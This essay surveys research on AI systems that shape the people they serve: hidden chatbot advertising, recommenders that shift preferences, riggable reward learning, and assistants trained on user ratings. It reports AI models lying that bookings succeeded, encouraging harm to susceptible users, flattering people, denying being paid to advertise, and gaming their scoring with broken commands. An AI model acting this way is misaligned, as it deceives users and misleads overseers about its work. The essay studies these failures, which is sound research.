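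Depending on the group, 67 to 88 percent of participants who got adverts noticed products or brands in the replies, but far fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the replies seem better sourced. Before anyone had mentioned advertising, people rated the GPT-4o chatbot with hidden adverts as more credible and helpful than the one without adverts.

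With adverts, the replies were slightly worse, if anything. A smaller version of GPT-4o scored 62.2 percent instead of 64.6 on a broad test of knowledge and 28.2 instead of 30.8 on a coding test, while its scores on four other tests changed little. One participant objected when the assistant added a passage about making classroom materials on Canva, a design platform, to a teacher's draft cover letter. Had the letter been sent, an employer would have read a paid endorsement as a statement about the applicant.

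About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Many more, roughly 18, asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to stop. This is natural in a chat, but it relies on the chatbot to answer truthfully, and one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. In a later article, Tang and Shin (2026) add that some participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

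In slides on the work, Tang, Sun and colleagues report that people received products 19.1 percent more positively when GPT-4o advertised them without a label. But each group had only about 30 people, so comparisons between groups are rough, and a handful of people could account for the difference. The chatbot also advertised whenever the topic allowed, almost eight times per conversation on average, which is probably more than a company would risk. The researchers recorded attitudes, not purchases, so the book experiment is still better evidence of what people choose.

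### What the operators allow

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the adverts had reached 89 countries by October, and OpenAI had reported advertising revenue at a rate of 1 billion dollars a year. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), updated in August, sets out the policy. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see adverts, but subscribers to the more expensive plans do not. Adverts are labelled and appear apart from the answer. Advertisers can't see people's chats and get only totals, such as the number of clicks.

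OpenAI's policy prohibits advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the same promise in a January post, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". The technical design is consistent with this promise. According to EconoTimes, one system writes the reply while another, which includes a language model trained for the task, reads the conversation and proposes adverts. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the process includes an auction.

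Other parts of the policy are less settled. OpenAI's page says past chats can help determine which adverts a person sees, but *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that only the current conversation counts. The original rules kept adverts away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI began accepting some health and finance adverts in August and had changed its advertising rules four times since March.

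The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) describes advertising as also moving into Google's Gemini. But Anthropic's Claude was staying free of adverts early that year, according to *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, a blog post that the software company Stands published when ChatGPT's adverts were still limited to the United States.

If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, the 61 percent in the book experiment is not an estimate of its adverts' effect. Salvi and colleagues told their models to argue for the sponsor, which OpenAI's policy rules out. Under that policy, a separate advert can still reach the news reader while she is comparing papers, but the assistant won't criticise the Ledger on the Courier's behalf. The policy covers only payments for particular answers, so it would not stop a company from training its assistant to steer conversations towards subjects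 that attract advertisers.

Outsiders also find it hard to check whether an assistant is steering users. In March, OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the adverts. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of advertisers, because people in these experiments were often content with the assistants that steered them. A better check would be to ask the same model the same questions many times, on plans with and without adverts, and compare how it describes advertisers' products and their rivals.

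## Systems trained to satisfy preferences they can change

Researchers had instructed the chat assistants to promote sponsored books. A system can also come to influence people without a sponsor or such an instruction, if its score rises when they change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Feeds typically choose posts to maximise the chance that a user will click. They can do this by finding posts the user already likes, but Russell argued that making the user more predictable works better. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so moving users towards the extremes would bring more clicks. In a later statement for the US Senate, Russell listed this gradual change in people's preferences and personalities among the risks of existing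 AI.

A system can learn by trial and error to show posts that make users easier to serve, even if no one intends it to. This can happen only if the system's score includes later clicks, some users are easier to serve than others, and posts can turn one kind of user into the other.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and raises an objection. A feed can make someone more predictable by introducing her to a video channel that she then follows for months. She has learned that the channel exists, but what she wants from a video may not have changed. Russell's claim is stronger because it implies that people's wants change even when their information stays the same.

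### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument a mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the system observes a state s and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. The system is trained to maximise its total score over H steps, known as its horizon. Because R never changes, using it to represent what people want treats their preferences as fixed.

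Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, and a separate reward function R_θ for each value of θ. An action now affects both the world and the person, through the probability

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same action can therefore be good according to one cognitive state and bad according to another, and the model does not specify which state should be used to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so θ can change without a change in the preferences themselves.

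In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that the system's score for each step is Bob's own judgement at that moment, which is roughly what a feed measures when it counts clicks. Pushing him at every step then earns

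−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

If doing nothing earned zero, influence would earn more whenever H exceeded 2. The paper's appendix gives a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, where doing nothing earns 10 a step. Influence then earns more when 100(H − 2) is greater than 10H, or when H is above about 2.2. Because H is a whole number of steps, the minimum is three in both cases.

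| Steps (H) | Push at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A larger initial loss of score would only delay the point at which influencing the person gives the system a higher total score. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two cognitive states, predictable effects and a change that the system cannot undo. In these cases, influence is optimal over any sufficiently long horizon if the changed person yields a higher average score per step in the long run.

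In the second example, Diana is slumped on the couch with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge until she has started exercising, and then she welcomes it. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people who object to what happens to Bob would be happy for Diana. A rule based only on the numbers can't allow the trainer and prohibit the conspiracy theories.

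Carroll and colleagues dispute the defence that Bob is better off because his total score is higher. On that defence, he would have scored the first push at −1,000 if he had minded enough. They reply that the later Bob could then raise his own score to cancel that out, and so on without end. They also construct a case in which influencing a person produces a higher total even though, both before and after the influence, she would rather the system did nothing. Before the influence, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by keeping her in a state of mind in which she scores everything highly, so a high total is poor evidence that it has served her well.

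### Scoring by what people wanted at the start

Scoring every step by what Bob wanted at the start can reward the system for preserving those preferences, a problem Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system will leave him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he lost interest for some other reason, the system would score higher by drawing him back in. Updating his recorded preferences every few months may not help, because Bob would still ask for conspiracy theories if the system had kept him interested in them.

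Relying on a frozen record of preferences can also serve people badly when nobody has manipulated them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A feed based on her old tastes would keep showing her little political content.

A system scored by a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he won't pursue it. An assistant scored by his initial ambition will push him into poetry, which he then dislikes and rates at −10 per step. The system has changed his preferences in order to satisfy the old ones. Its score would be no lower however badly he rated his later life.

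### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including those used to score Bob and the poet. Each is a different answer to the question of which version of a person should judge the system's actions.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
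| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and it still pushes the poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the system | It gives no credit for helping her develop better preferences than she would have alone, and it still pushes the poet |
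| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing meets the condition |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | It can favour clickbait, and it makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it may still mean changing the person |
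| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing meets the condition |

Along with the constrained objective, the paper proposes ParetoUD, which combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". The system may change people only in ways that every version of them rates at least as highly as being left alone. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This can permit useful influence, as in the example of Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so the system must leave him alone. It must also leave Diana on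 the couch, because the tired Diana objects to being nudged.

A better objective may exist, but several plausible ones on the list fail even when the designers know every version of the person and how each action would change her, which no real developer does. Some of the definitions also depend on an action that counts as doing nothing, which a feed doesn't have because it always has to show something.

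Developers commonly justify recommenders as serving people's welfare by estimating and satisfying their preferences. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this justification leaves the systems without a coherent normative foundation. The dynamic model gives one reason to agree. If a system can change what people prefer, satisfying their new preferences doesn't show that it was right to change them.

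### Short and long horizons

Since influencing Bob doesn't increase the system's reward over one or two steps, developers might try to prevent such influence by shortening the horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. A system can't learn a strategy that takes twenty steps if training scores it over only five. A short horizon also discourages influence that lowers reward at first, as it does with Bob. But it leaves out the later losses from influence that raises reward immediately. A system scored on one click will use a misleading headline that earns a click today but makes the user trust the feed less next month. A system scored on months of use may learn to avoid that headline.

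YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to a 2019 talk cited by Carroll and colleagues. But a horizon long enough to reveal the downside of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to build a compulsive habit. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case and say it remains unclear whether real recommenders find such strategies.

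Developers may also have built systems that optimise over a longer horizon than they realise. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video separately but predicted watch time over the whole session. Suppose a feed shows the videos with the highest estimates of how long people will keep watching afterwards, and developers retrain the model on people's responses. The new data reflect what the improved feed showed next, so the new estimates include the benefit of the feed's later choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session, provided the estimates are accurate enough. In practice the estimates are noisy, audiences change, and platforms filter the results to add variety, so nobody knows how closely real feeds approach that policy.

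### Simulations in which influence emerges

Researchers have tested on simulated users whether training finds these strategies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which for a feed are its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They wanted to know when a change in training would reveal it.

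In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point at the next step, so it stands in for influence that sacrifices reward now to make the future easier. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, which means it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then used population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Copies that had cooperated a step earlier tended to score higher at selection, so cooperation spread even though no copy had been trained to look ahead.

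Some programs cooperated without any such selection. A Q-learner that ignored future rewards cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared steady cooperation, which earns 0 a step, with steady defection, which earns −0.5. It seldom received the extra half point for a single defection.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who saw articles they liked came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. The researchers had built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the finding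 is that changing the training method increased that influence even though the measure of success stayed the same. They also tried moving each recommender between separate groups of users so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The simulation separates two effects that are easy to confuse on a real platform. A feed may change what its users like, or it may drive some users away. If moderate readers leave a news app, its average user becomes more extreme even though nobody's views have changed.

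Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a more direct route, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made if trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. In their simulation, a recommender showed a user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two types of post. Because some research suggests that opposing views can polarise people, the researchers made left-wing users more likely to click on left-wing posts after seeing right-wing ones, and the reverse for right-wing users. They capped the chance of a click at 75 percent.

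A Q-learning program trained on these users learned a three-stage strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, posts that matched their tastes. The program also used the three-stage strategy on four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

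The polarising came early because the system needs enough later posts to recover the clicks it loses at first. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose it raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40 to 44 percent. Each later left-wing post then gains 0.04 clicks, so the system needs eight of them to recover the loss. The tactic therefore increases total clicks if 20 posts remain, but not if only five do.

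A cruder program did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced policies that polarised users even though a different policy offered similar rewards. The result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a developer could have given up the deliberate polarising with little loss of reward.

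Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preference" interchangeably with opinions, beliefs and interests, but what changes in their simulation is the chance of a click. They acknowledge that their simulated users do not reproduce polarisation in any detail. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately trained simulated feeds with rewards that encouraged manipulation, but states that the thesis is not meant to prove that this is happening now. The simulations support the claim that if posts can change people in ways that raise later scores, ordinary training can find and use the effect.

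### What studies of real platforms have found

The clearest evidence that a real feed can change people's opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative.

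Earlier experiments, including a large collaboration with Meta, found that switching the algorithm off changed political attitudes little. One of the X researchers told PsyPost that those participants might already have used an algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off could not show the effect of switching it on. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) adds that the effects on X persisted after people returned to the chronological feed. If so, the earlier results are weaker evidence that the algorithm is harmless.

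The results only partly fit Russell's argument. They show that an algorithm can increase engagement and change opinions at the same time, but not that it changed opinions because doing so increased engagement. The direction of the change also fits his argument poorly. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* reports that liberals moved slightly towards conservative positions, while conservatives and independents moved further. If the feed had been making people more predictable by pushing each side towards its own extreme, liberals should have moved left. A simpler explanation is that the feed showed people more conservative material.

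It is also unclear whether underlying preferences changed. The survey asked about policy preferences and current events, and people can change their answers to such questions because they read different facts or claims. The persistence of the changes doesn't rule this out, because beliefs can persist too. Users may also have followed new accounts while the algorithm was on, and posts from those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed.

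*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that relying only on YouTube's recommendations led, on average, to less partisan viewing than real users had chosen. The study tested the main worry about YouTube, which is that its recommendations lead people to ever more partisan videos. It compared automated accounts that copied real users' viewing with accounts that began the same way and then followed recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When an account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting its partisan history within about 30 videos, though the homepage changed more slowly.

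This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender hasn't generally pulled people towards partisan videos since the company made changes in 2019. It can't show how recommendations affect viewers' tastes, because bots don't have tastes that could change. The real viewers' choices that the bots copied may also reflect years of earlier recommendations.

A third kind of study follows the recommender as well as its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a large randomised experiment in which a short-video platform ran a temporary campaign meant to weaken loops of engagement. The campaign changed what people did, and the algorithm learned from the resulting data. After the campaign ended, the updated recommendations reinforced those loops. The study confirms that users and the recommender influence each other on a real platform. It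 also shows why lasting changes in behaviour are hard to interpret. People may be watching different videos because their tastes have changed or because the feed now offers them different videos.

Evidence that deployed recommenders have shifted people's underlying preferences is therefore weak, and evidence that they did so because their training rewarded it is weaker still. A platform could test Russell's claim by randomly giving some users a feed scored on the next click and others a feed scored on months of use. After a year, it would put everyone on the same feed and ask them, privately and without payment, what they would like to see. If Russell is right, the second group would have changed more, and in ways that made them easier to serve. The platform would also have to show both groups the same range of channels and topics before asking, to separate changes in taste from differences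 in what users had learned was available.

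## Systems that learn their goal from answers they can influence

A feed can gain in the way Russell described only by changing what a user likes. But a system that asks people what they want, and is rewarded for providing it, may only have to change their answers, and one small payment could be enough to do that.

### A bribe for saying "coffee"

Suppose a drinks machine serves people who are equally likely to want tea or coffee. Its tea is poor, worth 1 to someone who wants tea, and its coffee is good, worth 3 to someone who wants coffee. Neither drink is worth anything to a person who wanted the other. The machine asks each person what she wants, takes her answer as its goal and scores the drink by that goal. If it simply asks, its average score is

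½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Now suppose the machine can pay people to say "coffee", and they all take the money. It records 3 for every cup, minus the payment b. Honest asking would yield 2, so the machine gains from any bribe below 1. With a bribe of 0.50, it records 2.50 per person. But half of these people wanted tea, so the drinks are really worth 1.50 on average, less than with honest asking.

A tea drinker who understood the arrangement would refuse, because a bribe of less than 1 doesn't make up for losing a cup of tea worth 1 to her. So the bribe works only on people who don't realise that their answer decides their drink, perhaps because they gave it in a survey weeks earlier. The machine could also influence the answer without paying, for example by asking "Coffee, as usual?" Chat assistants rarely pay their users, but they write the text that users read before rating them.

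### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties that would rule out such bribes. They consider a system that acts on its reward function while still learning it. A learning process, as they define it, is a rule that uses the full history h of the system's actions and observations to assign a probability to each possible reward function R. The drinks machine's rule assigns all the probability to whichever drink the person named.

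A process is unriggable if no policy changes the expected result of learning. To check this, one takes a policy π (a way of choosing actions), averages the learned reward function over all the histories that π could produce, and compares policies. For the drinks machine:

- Asking honestly gives ½R(tea) + ½R(coffee).
- Paying for "coffee" gives R(coffee).

The two averages differ, so the machine's learning is riggable.

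A process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that hold whatever the system does. Formally, some rule must assign reward functions to possible worlds μ, and the system must learn only by working out which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible worlds μ

The drinks machine fails this test too. When it asks without paying, the answer "tea" proves that the person is a tea drinker, and the machine adopts tea as its goal with certainty. The rule must therefore assign tea to tea drinkers. When it pays, the answer "coffee" doesn't change the probability that the person is a tea drinker, yet the machine adopts coffee with certainty. To pass the test, the rule would have to assign coffee to tea drinkers as well, which is a contradiction.

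Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the way someone investigates a fixed fact can't change what they should expect, on average, to find. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap its goal to making the other side win. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They also prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected results, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough.

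The drinks machine would stop offering bribes if it interpreted paid answers correctly. Everyone says "coffee" when paid, so the answer is no evidence of what they prefer, and the machine should still treat tea and coffee as equally likely. Its best choice would then be to serve coffee, for an expected reward of 1.50 minus the bribe, which is less than the 2 it gets by asking without a bribe. This only works if the machine knows how payment affects answers.

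A riggable system can also gain by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a child who can ask either parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, with 0.1 subtracted for each step. In one version, the program already knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. Becoming a banker without asking therefore scored ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under that rule, and the program learned never to ask. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, it earned −0.1. The drinks machine could do the same with a known tea drinker. Asking her would earn 1, but serving coffee without asking would earn 1.50 if its rule treats people it hasn't asked as equally likely to want either drink.

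Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Developers who want an unriggable process would have to decide a great deal in advance and would then struggle to correct their mistakes. Companies that keep retraining chat assistants on users' ratings have instead chosen a process they can modify as it runs.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

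Researchers who study how language models learn from ratings have mostly looked at sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief that the prompt reveals. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), sycophancy can grow in training because a reward model fitted to people's ratings learns to favour agreement regardless of accuracy.

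*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training on user ratings can produce worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and wrote about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. Other language models played users who discussed problems such as gambling, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. Language models also rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards the top sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth.

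Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always failed but users couldn't see this, and the assistant learned to tell them their booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, some who rewarded it and others who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent could be influenced in this way, the assistant learned to pick them out, much as coupon systems find the customers who respond to a discount. It encouraged these users and behaved well with everyone else.

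The assistant could see background notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but it could also target users without those descriptions. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to target those whose notes showed a liking for red instead of blue. When the opening messages were identical and there were no such clues, it told users apart by the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

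The attempted fixes worked only partly:

- **More safety training.** The researchers mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 percent of the training material. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harm, though it improved the assistant's scores on standard tests.
- **Filtering.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, vetoed harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

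Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the problem. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored no worse than the original model.

The experiment shows that training can produce such strategies, but it can't show how often this happens with real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of it are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out to be enjoyable. The experiment also doesn't show that the assistant changed what anyone wanted. The false booking confirmations changed what users believed, and the users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" better suits deeper, more lasting influence, such as changing preferences.

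### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model was used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. After the update, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

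That trial was a poor check because the training had aimed partly to raise users' approval. A drinks machine that bribes its customers would also do well in a trial that counted how many got what they said they wanted. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but training for long-term satisfaction can reward other kinds of influence.

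The episode is weaker evidence about ratings than it may seem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Some of the behaviour may also predate the update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The same investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when tests showed that users kept coming back.

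### Tests with real users

Meta ran a more controlled test on its own assistant, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant, each trained with a different weight on the heart reward.

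| Weight on the heart | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both assistants trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Hearts are rare, so the 28 percent increase amounts to about 3 extra hearts for every 10,000 replies. Some of these may have been sincere, because the replies also became more cheerful. As with the Courier's ratings, the increase alone doesn't show whether people were better served.

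Another team at Meta, which builds AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against training directly on such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and seldom give one to a clarifying question. A model fitted to those ratings therefore favours flattery and long answers. The team used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate replies for training. Its main reward, which came from paid annotators, could also mislead. The twelfth version of the model beat its predecessor in about 70 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model, yet engagement among users fell.

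*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trained a coding model on users' responses and released new versions as often as every five hours. Part of the score depended on the edits the model made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding those cases instead of counting them as failures. Like the simulated child who never asked his parents, the model scored better by avoiding a verdict, though it did so partly by asking questions. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the scoring.

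Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get something done and complain when they can't. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less convincing for flattery, because a flattered user has no obvious reason to complain.

### When influence is welcome

Forbidding a system to influence people's answers at all could rule out influence they would welcome. A cook may get a sceptical diner to like aubergine by serving her some, for example, and she may be glad of it. But if the cook believes whatever the diner said last, his learning is riggable, because serving the dish changes the expected answer just as a bribe would.

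The cook's influence becomes acceptable if the goal is what the diner would choose after tasting the dish. Suppose half of people ask the drinks machine for tea, but one in five of them would prefer its coffee if they tried it, while everyone who asks for coffee would still want it. If the goal is the drink each person would choose after tasting both, 40 percent of people want tea and 60 percent want coffee, whatever the machine does. If it offers a free sip before asking, the answer shows which drink the person would choose. If it doesn't, it should treat the answer "tea" as only 80 percent reliable. The average result of learning is the same either way, so the process is unriggable.

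The machine now has a good reason to offer the sip. Without the sip, the best policy is to serve people what they ask for, which is worth ½ × 0.8 × 1 + ½ × 3 = 1.90 on average. With the sip, the average rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.20. A sip is therefore worth offering if the penalty for offering it is less than 0.30. A bribe would still reveal nothing.

A ban on all influence would stop the machine from offering a customer a sip as well as from bribing her. It couldn't tell her that the milk had run out, or correct her belief that the coffee was decaffeinated, because either might change her answer. It might not be able to ask what she wants, since the wording of a question can sway the reply. Staying silent wouldn't avoid influence either, because people get used to whatever they are served.

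Designers therefore have to decide which influences should count. A sip seems fair and a bribe does not, but a month of free coffee is harder to judge. It might help someone discover that she likes coffee, or give her a habit she didn't want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while gradually shaping them to suit its own objectives. Armstrong and colleagues' definitions don't rule this out. Suppose the designers set the goal as whatever she would choose after a month of free coffee. That choice is a fixed fact about her, so the learning process can be uninfluenceable even if the free coffee created the habit.

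## Telling a person's own desire from an engineered one

Someone who comes to like coffee after a month of free cups has acquired the taste, as every other coffee drinker has. Parents, friends, schools and advertisements all give people desires they would not otherwise have had. If an outside cause were enough to make a desire engineered, hardly anyone would have desires of their own beyond hunger and thirst. The difference between an engineered desire and a person's own has to lie in the kind of cause, or in how the person regards the desire now.

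### Silk shirts and Jane Austen

Economists debated this question long before AI systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) disputed the idea that more production is always worth having because it satisfies people's wants. He argued that a person's want is urgent only if it is "original with himself". He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to find him a shirt. But if he raised the demons himself, and each shirt stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

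Galbraith thought that producers created wants through advertising and then satisfied them. He argued that producers could not justify their output by pointing to wants they had created themselves, though he didn't mind if a want had a bizarre or even immoral origin.

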